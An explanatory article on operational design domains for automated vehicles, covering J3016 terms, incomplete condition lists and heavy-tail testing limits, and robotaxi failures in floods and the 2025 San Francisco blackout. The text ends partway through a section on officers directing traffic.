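# Operational design domains in use: unlisted conditions, change after deployment, and step-by-step expansion

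## What an operational design domain is, and how it can fail to match the road

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which engineers intend an automated vehicle to drive itself, including the places and types of road, the speeds, the weather, and the hours of the day. Companies that run robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver, write an ODD for their service, and regulators use it to decide where the taxis may go. Conditions on the road do not always match this description. Streets flood, cities repaint lanes, and new kinds of vehicle appear that nobody anticipated when the company applied for its permit. Operators also want to expand the domain, because a taxi that serves one district in fair weather is a poor business. Much of the practical argument about driverless cars is over what evidence operators should need before each expansion.

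### The standard terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not the system is limited to a particular domain. The driving task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which a given system is "specifically designed to function". It can include environmental, geographic and time-of-day limits, and it can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent.

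SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and Levels 3 to 5 involve an ADS. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, no human has to be ready, but the system works only inside its ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits and could drive wherever a typically skilled person could. SAE International's September 2026 edition of the standard has plainer descriptions of the levels and a note that the document is not a safety standard. The 2021 wording still matters in law, since *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), refers to it by date.

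Driverless operation means that no human in the vehicle is responsible for intervening, and anyone on board is a passenger. Humans can still help through remote assistance, in which remote staff give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS continues to drive. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and clears the vehicle to proceed.

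A vehicle that leaves its domain should stop safely or hand over to a human driver.

### Who writes an ODD, and what for

In California, the manufacturer writes the ODD and submits it in its application to the DMV, which grants a permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that a company that wants a larger area must file an amended application and wait for approval. The Commission decides the narrower question of whether the company may carry paying passengers.

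The ODD guides design long before any permit is issued, because engineers need it to choose sensors and to collect data for training and testing the software. Drafting one is less orderly than the standard definition might suggest. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people, most of them at car-parts suppliers and carmakers, about how they draft ODDs. One started from a use case and explored the conditions in which it would occur. Another started with a draft ODD, cut the list of use cases to fit, then widened the draft as the team learned what the system could do, adjusting both until they matched. All the interviewees complained that the ODD has no standard format. The study also found that teams often failed to document their assumptions about the surroundings, and those assumptions become important once something goes wrong.

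Testing rules also refer to the ODD. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires makers of light vehicles to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before they apply to deploy. The minimum is the same whether the ODD covers a few streets in daytime or half a state in all weather. For heavy trucks, part of the test mileage may come from outside California if the trucks drove it in a comparable ODD, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

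Lastly, the ODD sets the scope of the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ODD defines most of that use. California now requires applicants to submit a safety case covering hardware, software and operational readiness, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft UN regulation as resting on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

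### A published ODD

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, must file its ODD with the California authorities. The table summarizes Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which covers both vehicle models the company uses in the state.

| Attribute | What the ODD contains |
|---|---|
| Road type | Every type that ride-hailing and delivery can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
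| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | "All rain, fog, and other conditions", but no driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway |
| Time of day | All hours |
| Operating parameters | Waymo may change the limits for some or all vehicles, for example at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, last enlarged on November 21, 2025 |

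When the California DMV first let Waymo sell rides, it approved a very broad domain that covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and driving in rain and light fog. Other companies have held much tighter permits. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, a list of approved domains by company, showed that WeRide could drive only in the daytime and at up to 50 mph. Zoox could drive at up to 40 or 45 mph, depending on the city, and in nothing worse than light rain and fog.

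Waymo's current statement excludes very little. Apart from the limits of the map, the only hard exclusion is widespread snow or ice, and the statement gives no depth or percentage at which accumulation counts as widespread. Most day-to-day precautions fall under the row on operating parameters. Waymo can tighten these parameters on its own authority without publishing the settings.

### What the ODD is not

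The geofence is the mapped boundary outside which the vehicles will not drive themselves. It sets only one attribute of the ODD, the area, so a car can be well inside the geofence and still outside the ODD, for instance on an icy street in San Francisco. People often treat the ODD as a shape on a map, and Waymo's filing encourages this by captioning its map of Northern California "Waymo Operational Design Domain Map". The geofence on a given day can also be smaller than the area on the permit, because Waymo reserves the right to adjust geographic limits as it does the others. When the permitted area grows, paying riders may have to wait to use the new part. The California Public Utilities Commission approved fares for the November 2025 enlargement only in August 2026.

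Field conditions are the conditions vehicles actually meet, whether or not anyone listed them. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines the operational domain as the whole physical setting in which vehicles move, including terrain, infrastructure, weather, and traffic. The ODD is the subset of that domain in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely. The ODD specification is a finite list of statements meant to define that subset. In Shakeri's toy example, three statements limit the system to motorways, to places where pedestrians are prohibited, and to speeds of up to 60 km/h. Each statement is about an attribute of the surroundings or the vehicle and is either true or false at a given time and place.

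At a few sites, the conditions listed in the operational design domain nearly match those the vehicle encounters. SAE International gives the example of airport shuttles, which have run without drivers for decades on tracks enclosed by barriers. Nobody can fence off a city like this, and open traffic produces practically endless combinations of light, weather, objects and behaviour.

The ODD can also be narrower or broader than the conditions the system can handle. It can be narrower because, as SAE International notes, a manufacturer may set limits for business reasons such as revenue or managing risk. It can be broader because the definition depends on what the system was designed to do, not on how well it does it. J3016 is explicit about this for the levels of automation, which manufacturers assign and nobody measures. A system designed for Level 5 would not drop to Level 4 merely because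 it encountered a road it could not drive. The same reasoning seems to apply to an ODD, so if a company designed its system for heavy rain, heavy rain is in the ODD even if the system handles it badly.

### Gaps, drift and changes to the boundary

A hypothetical robotaxi service in a river town has an ODD that covers the town's streets at up to 35 mph, day and night, in dry weather and rain.

An ODD gap is a condition that a vehicle meets on the road and that the ODD neither includes nor excludes. For example, the river rises over the quay road one dry afternoon, and a taxi meets 20 centimetres of standing water. The ODD covers rain but has no entry for water lying on the road, so the standing water is an ODD gap.

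On a wet night, another taxi brakes hard on an empty street because it has mistaken the reflection of a traffic light for a second light. This is a capability gap, because rain and darkness are both in the ODD but the system handles them badly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case using the terms of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A road sign that requires vehicles to stop is within the system's scope, but the software was never trained on anything like it. The sign is the triggering condition because it exposes this existing weakness. The software misreads the sign, and the car may fail to stop. The car may still stop if the software mistakes the sign for another that requires a stop.

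In spring the town reserves one lane of the high street for buses, but the taxis' stored map still shows it as open to everyone. This is drift, a change in the world, the map or the software after approval that makes the ODD or its evidence out of date. Abrecht and colleagues point out that developers had not foreseen the electric scooter, that many datasets contained no examples of it, and that detection software would generally have classed a rider as a pedestrian. Drift can cause either an ODD gap or a capability gap. For example, the first scooter in town created an ODD gap for a service whose ODD listed pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, but a capability gap for one whose ODD covered "all road users", even if both services ran the same software.

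The operator then applies to drive across the bridge into the next town, on a road with a 50 mph limit. This is an expansion step, a single deliberate enlargement of the domain. Removing the safety driver would also be an expansion step, even if the map stayed the same, because the system would then have to work without human supervision.

After the flood, the operator closes the quay road to its taxis whenever the river gauge passes a certain mark. A deliberate reduction like this is called a contraction. Operators may make one voluntarily or on a regulator's order. In the United States, a contraction may come with a recall, a formal safety-defect filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. The usual remedy in an ADS recall is new software or tighter operating limits, sent to the vehicles over the air.

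### Why it matters which gap it was, and why people disagree

An ODD gap is a fault in the description of the domain. Whoever drew up the domain is responsible, as to some degree is the regulator who approved it with the omission. The operator must decide whether the condition is in or out, then either gather evidence that the system can handle it or give the vehicle some means of avoiding it. With a capability gap, the description was clear, but the company had presented the system as fit for rain when it was not. The remedy is engineering, such as better training data or a different sensor, and perhaps a narrower domain until the work is done. The safety case never covered the condition in an ODD gap, whereas in a capability gap it covered the condition and was wrong, which ought to cast doubt on whatever else rested on the same kind of evidence.

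In practice the two remedies overlap. Suppose the river-town operator writes "no standing water" into its ODD. The taxis can follow the new rule only if they can recognise standing water or are given its location, and they may have been unable to recognise it in the first place. A map is enough to exclude a district, but excluding a condition that comes and goes requires an additional capability.

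The wording of the ODD often leaves it unclear whether a failure is a capability gap or an ODD gap. Waymo's published text, for example, does not settle the case of the flooded road. The phrase "all rain, fog, and other conditions" could include the result of a storm, in which case a car that drives into the water has shown a capability gap. It could also refer only to weather, which would leave the statement with no attribute for water on the road and make the failure an ODD gap. Flooded roads might even be excluded without being listed, because SAE International names them among the conditions that a human driver could not manage either, in which even a Level 5 vehicle would pull over and wait.

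An ODD can fail to match the road partly because nobody has settled how to treat conditions it leaves out. Shakeri's three statements do not cover fog. A car doing 50 km/h on a foggy motorway with no pedestrians satisfies all three, so by strict logic it is inside the specified domain, although the engineers may never have considered fog. Software that monitors the ODD by checking the three statements would not trigger a stop unless a separate check on the sensors caught the problem. If the list instead permits only what it names, the car would have to stop for anything unusual. Experts who compile lists of attributes also disagree about what to include. Shakeri notes that some standards might count the type of asphalt while others would leave it out as too detailed.

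Under J3016, a passing change, such as a short stretch of worn lane markings, does not necessarily take the vehicle out of its ODD. The ADS determines when conditions have become bad enough to require a stop or a handover. After a crash, whether the car was still inside its ODD can therefore depend on a threshold in the company's software that outsiders have not seen. The undocumented assumptions that Heyn and colleagues found make this even harder to establish, because the company itself may have no record of whether its engineers meant to cover the condition.

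An operator will usually prefer to call a failure an ODD gap, which makes it sound unforeseeable, while an injured person's lawyer will prefer to call it a capability gap, which makes it sound like a promise the company did not keep. A broad ODD like Waymo's weakens the operator's argument, because a company that has claimed nearly every road, speed and type of weather can call few conditions unlisted. A narrow, detailed ODD leaves more room for genuine gaps, and a regulator can also learn much more from it about what the company has tested.

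## Why no list of driving conditions is complete

A narrow, detailed ODD is easier to check than a broad one, but even someone who writes an ODD carefully will leave conditions out. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) tried to list everything an ODD writer should consider. NHTSA's guidance at the time named road types, geography, speed, weather and "other" constraints, and they had learned on earlier projects that the list of "other" constraints could be very long. Their list, which they call "almost certainly incomplete", includes road camber, electromagnetic interference, funeral processions, street dining and smashed insects on a sensor.

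### Combinations

Combinations of entries are a bigger problem than the length of the list. Koopman and Fratrik sort their entries along four axes: operating conditions, the objects and events a vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may suffer. A developer must either declare each combination across the four axes outside the domain or make sure the vehicle can handle it. Even unlikely combinations matter, because in a large fleet some vehicle will meet one fairly often.

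Suppose an ODD has only 12 attributes, such as road type, weather and light, and each can take 5 values. That gives 5 to the power of 12, or 244,140,625, possible combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, a team would need about 464 years to try them all, and a thirteenth attribute would multiply that by five.

Software testers often avoid this problem by testing every pair of values instead of every full combination. There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 attributes, and each choice gives 25 pairs of values, so there are only 1,650 pairs. Each test sets all 12 attributes and covers 66 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

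Pair testing can miss a fault that needs three or more conditions to appear together. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A full set of pair tests must include every pair of these conditions, but it may never put all four in one test. The example with 12 attributes has 309,375 four-way combinations, and each test covers 495 of them, so 40 tests would cover about 6% at most. Most of the rest are probably harmless, because a car that copes with each condition alone will usually cope with them together, but the exceptions are hard to find.

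Some exceptions consist of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still lack this case. Testing more combinations would help only if someone had listed whether the pole is fixed as a condition.

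### The heavy tail

Koopman argues that fixing surprises as the fleet encounters them can replace listing conditions in advance only if there are few kinds of surprise. A developer who relies on this approach expects the surprises to run out eventually.

Suppose a fleet meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. If the surprises fall evenly into 10 kinds, the fleet will meet 5 kinds in roughly 6.5 million miles, and fixing those 5 removes half of all surprises. If they fall evenly into 10,000 kinds, the fleet must drive about 100 million miles to meet 100 kinds, and fixing all 100 removes only 1% of surprises. This takes twenty times as many repairs but raises the average distance between surprises only from 1,000,000 miles to about 1,010,000. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same comparison with 100 kinds and 100,000 kinds. After a billion test miles, the fleet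 has met each of the 100 kinds about ten times, but only 1% of the 100,000 kinds.

Real surprises are unlikely to be spread so evenly. *Coverage Driven Metrics*, a 2020 post on Koopman's blog, uses the rule of thumb that 10% of the kinds of surprise cause 90% of the trouble. If there were 1,000 kinds, fixing the 100 most common would raise the average distance between surprises from one million miles to ten million. Each of the other 900 kinds would then turn up about once in nine billion miles, so fixing any one of them would barely change the total. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that events too rare to matter individually still matter together. A team that expected later fixes to help as much as the early ones would be far too optimistic.

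How heavy the tail is on real roads is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument also assumes that each kind needs its own fix. If training on one strangely shaped vehicle helps the software with other strange vehicles, one fix removes many kinds. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an early statement of the argument, accepts that generalizing from observed cases will help. But Koopman now adds that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was aimed at.

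### Estimating what nobody has seen

An operator can use its own logs to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind it has not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of all events so far. Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War for decrypting Enigma messages, according to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018).

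In an invented log of 200,000 unusual events, 400 kinds occur exactly once. The estimate is 400 / 200,000, or 0.2%, so about one further event in 500 should be of a new kind. This is because any event in the log could have come last, and it would then have been new only if the log held no other event of its kind, which is true of 400 of the 200,000 events.

An operator could use the same calculation to see which of Koopman's two fleets its own resembles. Each fleet logs about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind has occurred several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%.

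The 0.2% estimate has a wide margin of error. For the invented log, a standard bound of the type used as a baseline in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit of about 1.3% with 95% confidence. That limit is valid only if the operator checks the data once, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who checks every week and launches when the number looks good needs a bound that stays valid under repeated checking, and Li and colleagues derive one. In their test on records of AI coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

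These calculations assume that events are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Under that assumption, the chance of meeting something new can only fall as the log grows. Drift breaks the assumption. When electric scooters arrive in a town, the chance jumps, but the estimate doesn't change because the log hasn't changed. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the rates can change arbitrarily from one draw to the next. Koopman (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that any software update or change on the roads may invalidate mileage records.

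Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and service if the operator knows the size of the difference. For example, a company that tests in rain twice as often as its customers ride in rain can give each event recorded in rain half the weight. Weighting can't correct for a condition that never came up in testing, such as hail in a desert city.

It is also doubtful that the events are independent. One flood can put forty taxis in the same trouble in an afternoon. That adds forty events to the log but no kind of event seen exactly once, so the estimate falls even though the operator has learned about only one kind of event. The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the events. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) showed this with data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor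 and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the same recordings then fell in thinly sampled states. Similarly, an operator who files deer and kangaroos together under "animal" will get a more reassuring estimate than one who keeps them apart. The distinction could matter, since the *Coverage Driven Metrics* post describes a test car in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed an animal's feet were on the ground.

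*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before it contains, with a given confidence, every category more common than a chosen frequency. This is a reasonable definition of a complete dataset, but a dataset that meets it can still lack the rarer categories that make up the heavy tail.

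### Permitted conditions and exclusions

An author cannot name every driving condition, so the treatment of unlisted conditions depends on whether the ODD lists what is permitted or what is excluded. If it lists permitted conditions, any other condition is outside the domain, and the vehicle must stop, hand over control or keep away until someone adds that condition to the list. If it lists exclusions, the vehicle keeps driving in unlisted conditions because they count as inside the domain.

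Listing permitted conditions and listing excluded ones are interchangeable when every condition has been named. In Shakeri's notation, road type has three values (motorway, regional and rural), so permitting only motorways is the same as excluding the other two. The two lists differ when the vehicle meets a fourth type, such as a gravel track around roadworks, which only the list of exclusions would allow.

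A permitted list can also let in conditions that nobody considered. The foggy motorway satisfied all three of Shakeri's statements because none mentioned visibility. A permitted list treats an overlooked attribute as an exclusion list would, allowing any value, unless it ends with a rule that anything unmentioned is outside the domain. Nobody could follow that rule literally, because every street differs from every other in some respect, so somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

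When a list of permitted conditions has a gap, the car stops needlessly, which annoys passengers and can be dangerous in moving traffic. The operator also has to produce evidence before each addition to the list. Engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues described ODDs that start out too strict and grow only as the team proves small extensions safe, which slows development. They also thought it impossible to list every scenario, and knew of no standard method for showing that an ODD was complete. If a list of excluded conditions has a gap, the car drives in conditions that nobody tested. Waymo's California statement, with its one weather exclusion, is close to this kind of list. For conditions that nobody named, a permitted list seems the safer default where stopping is safe. Stopping is usually safe for a slow shuttle on a private road, but often isn't on a freeway.

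Either kind of list can change its meaning while its text stays the same. An ODD that permits "all urban roads" covers whatever the standard vocabulary counts as an urban road, so a new edition with an extra road type would enlarge the domain without any new evidence. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) proposes tying every ODD to one version of the vocabulary, with a conversion step that shows the user any change in meaning. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), a British guide to writing ODDs, adds to the vocabulary with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

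### Domains drawn from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to derive the ODD from recorded operation. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, such as speed or altitude. The method gives every point a local score, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the local scores a₁, a₂ and so on into a total:

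a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × …

A new condition gets a total score near 1 if it is close to at least one recorded condition, and near 0 if it is far from all of them. It counts as inside the ODD if its total score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-back recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of them. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby local scores until those conditions get a low total score.

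Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal. Over 99% of the test conditions the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of the held-back recordings, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that belonged to the domain for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the domain.

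In effect, the method produces a list of permitted conditions based on what the fleet happened to do. Christensen and colleagues say that the result reflects where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore includes a risky manoeuvre that the fleet performs every day and excludes a harmless road that it never visited. People still choose the parameters, so an ODD defined by speed, light and rainfall has no dimension for water on the road. A city street would probably need many more dimensions than two aircraft do, and the method was already sensitive to its settings with five. In one artificial test with sparse data, the derived domain overlapped the true one by at most 3% with one setting for the width of the local scores and by up to 59% with another.

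Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, think that any ODD written in human terms describes the wrong thing. People divide driving into rain, fog, junctions and pedestrians because those categories matter to human drivers. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may not match those categories. They give the example of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. Koopman's team found a more worrying case, which few people drafting an ODD would think to exclude. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones.

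Ryan and McDermid therefore propose probing the trained network to find where it actually fails, building monitoring and safeguards around those places, and retraining only for serious gaps that nothing else can cover. Their position paper reports no experiment, and they admit they do not know how feasible the probing is. Each round of retraining may also change where the network fails, which would make the earlier findings out of date.

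### How complete an ODD needs to be

An incomplete ODD can still be useful, provided the conditions it leaves out are rare, mild or safely handled. Koopman says that developers do not need to catch every case, only enough for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and could easily need another decade. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes an argument of this type, in which a developer shows that the cases relevant to safety are very probably either known or similar enough to known ones. Errors on other cases would then not affect safety. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls for an ODD that the vehicle will very probably never leave, and a way to detect the rare occasions when it does.

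A hypothetical example shows how the three conditions work together. Suppose a taxi meets a dangerous unlisted condition once per million miles. It detects the problem and stops safely in nine cases out of ten, and one in twenty of the remaining cases ends in an injury. Unlisted conditions then lead to one injury per 200 million miles, even though the list is incomplete. A lower speed limit would reduce the harm from these encounters, and better detection would let the taxi handle more of them safely. The operator would still have to work out how many miles of driving are needed to confirm such a rate.

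The nine-in-ten figure is the hardest to justify. Machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so a taxi may not ask for help when it most needs it. When it does ask, according to Koopman (2026) in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, the vehicle must reduce the immediate risk and get a call through to a skilled assistant who is free, understands the scene and has the authority to act. In Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi asked a remote assistant whether a nearby vehicle was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus.

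The multiplication also treats surprises as independent, but Koopman, Kane and Black point out that across a fleet they often are not. Halloween costumes appear everywhere on the same evening, and every car runs the same software. A power cut can leave hundreds of taxis at dark traffic lights within the same minute. If the operator has enough staff to answer only a few dozen of them, a success rate measured on single calls will be much too high.

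## Robotaxi failures in conditions the operators had not planned for

Between 2023 and 2026, robotaxis in American cities drove into floodwater, fallen wires, wet concrete and police operations, and stopped in large numbers during a blackout. Human drivers occasionally face all of these conditions too, and sometimes handle them badly. Recall filings and bystanders' videos are often enough to tell whether the fault lay in the ODD, the software, or the staff and networks that support the cars.

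### Flooded roads in San Antonio

Waymo opened its San Antonio service in late February 2026. On April 4, an empty Waymo got stuck in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to WDBO's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*. On April 20, in heavy rain, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, and the floodwaters of Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later.

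In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form on which manufacturers report a defect, Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The report describes the defect as the possibility that, on faster roads, Waymo's cars may slow down for such water without stopping. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. One possible reason is that stopping in the lane of a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the software may favour continuing slowly when it cannot determine whether the water is passable. Continuing slowly works for a puddle, but a camera records the water's surface and not its depth, and a puddle and a creek can look much alike.

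Waymo's published ODD statement covers only California, so it does not show whether the domain in Texas included floods. But in its recall report, Waymo wrote that it had changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude "additional operating conditions" with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Those conditions were presumably in scope until the change on April 20, and the word "additional" suggests that Waymo already excluded some others. The software also had a category for water that might be impassable. Waymo had evidently considered floods, but its car handled one badly, so the failure was more a capability gap than an ODD gap.

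Waymo applied the new limits the same day to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall, through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The limits keep cars away from roads likely to flood when heavy rain is likely, so a car does not have to judge the depth of water. They work only as well as the forecast and the map predict where the water will be. Waymo's Safety Board decided on April 24 to issue a recall. On May 11, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the final remedy was still in development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

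Waymo's chronology in the recall report begins on April 20 and omits the car that got stuck on April 4. That incident may have happened on a road with speeds too low to fall under Waymo's definition of the defect. If so, the definition was too narrow, because that car also ended up in the water.

In May, after the interim limits took effect, a heavy downpour stranded another Waymo in Atlanta. Waymo then audited potential flood zones and gradually restored service over the summer, starting with drier markets such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The article also says Waymo withdrew all 3,791 vehicles nationwide after the Atlanta event, but this seems to be a confusion with the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles and limited where and when they could drive instead of taking them off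 the road.

Waymo reopened its San Antonio service to customers in September, after its cars had driven there without passengers for a few weeks. It had made its weather alerts react faster to heavy rain and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route. These changes are probably all or part of the final remedy for the recall, though CultureMap San Antonio does not connect the two.

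### Flooded roads in San Francisco

On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and cut the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other traffic. The bystander who filmed it said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

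Another passenger spent an hour and a half trying to get across the city centre from North Beach to Mission Bay. The car pulled over about ten times as it came to flooded streets. Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) also reported the suspension.

The San Antonio car had entered water it should have avoided, while the Oak Street car stopped at water that other drivers were crossing. Software that judges depth imperfectly will make both mistakes, and making it more cautious reduces the first but increases the second. This is better for anyone in the car but holds up the people behind it, especially when several cars stop on the same street, as apparently happened on Oak Street. Human drivers also misjudged the water that morning, and firefighters rescued two people whose cars had become stranded in floodwater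 elsewhere in the city.

By November, Waymo had been working on flooding for seven months, so it would struggle to call this storm a gap in its operational design domain, however one reads the weather entry in its California statement.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections, in some cases blocking them, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo's California ODD statement does not mention power cuts, but dark traffic lights were a known condition. California law tells drivers to treat them as all-way stops, and Waymo had designed its cars to do so.

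Three days later, Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. The California DMV and the Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident.

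A fleet can stall in this way even though each car can handle the condition, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an operator has 800 taxis and 10 remote assistants. If each call takes 2 minutes, the assistants can answer 300 calls an hour. On a normal day, each taxi calls once every 20 hours of driving, so the fleet makes 40 calls an hour and the assistants are idle most of the time.

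In a blackout, the taxis repeatedly meet dark traffic lights, and each now calls an assistant after every 20 minutes of driving. If all 800 kept moving, they would make 2,400 calls an hour, eight times what the staff can answer. A waiting taxi makes no new calls, so the queue stops growing once only 100 taxis are still moving, since they make the 300 calls an hour that the staff can answer. Another 10 are on a call, and the remaining 690 stand in the road for an average of 138 minutes each. The waits are this long even though every taxi in this example can cross a dark intersection and every assistant gives the right answer in two minutes.

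Hiring more staff helps less than one might expect:

| Change | Taxis moving | Taxis waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 assistants, a call every 20 minutes) | 100 | 690 | 138 minutes |
| Twice the staff (20 assistants) | 200 | 580 | 58 minutes |
| A tenth of the calls (10 assistants, a call every 200 minutes) | About 790 | Few | Short |

If each taxi called every 20 minutes, the operator would need at least 73 assistants to keep up, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Making the taxis call less often is much cheaper than employing that many assistants.

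Waymo did the same. It said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment, when it was especially cautious, and that it was now adapting them for a larger fleet. An update would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. But the checks existed to catch a car that had misjudged the intersection, so with fewer of them the software has to be right more often on its own. Although Waymo made the change as a repair, it is also an expansion step, because the cars rely less on human supervision. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence in favour of the change, but they would be better evidence if Waymo had also published how often the assistants overruled the car.

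A real backlog can be worse than the one in the example, because stopped taxis block other taxis and calls take longer when the scene is chaotic. The calls also need a working mobile network. In August 2023, about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in the streets of San Francisco's North Beach district. Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival on the other side of the city. The passenger stuck in the November 2026 storm could not reach Waymo's support line for riders, and guessed that too many people were calling at once. Separate assistants answer calls from the cars, but a storm can overload both services at the same time.

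### Police officers directing traffic

A police officer may stand in an intersection and direct traffic by hand when traffic lights fail or a big event ends. Waymo recalled its software over this condition in November 2026, on the same day as a separate recall over closed freeway lanes. Each recall seems to have covered the whole driverless fleet, which then had 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

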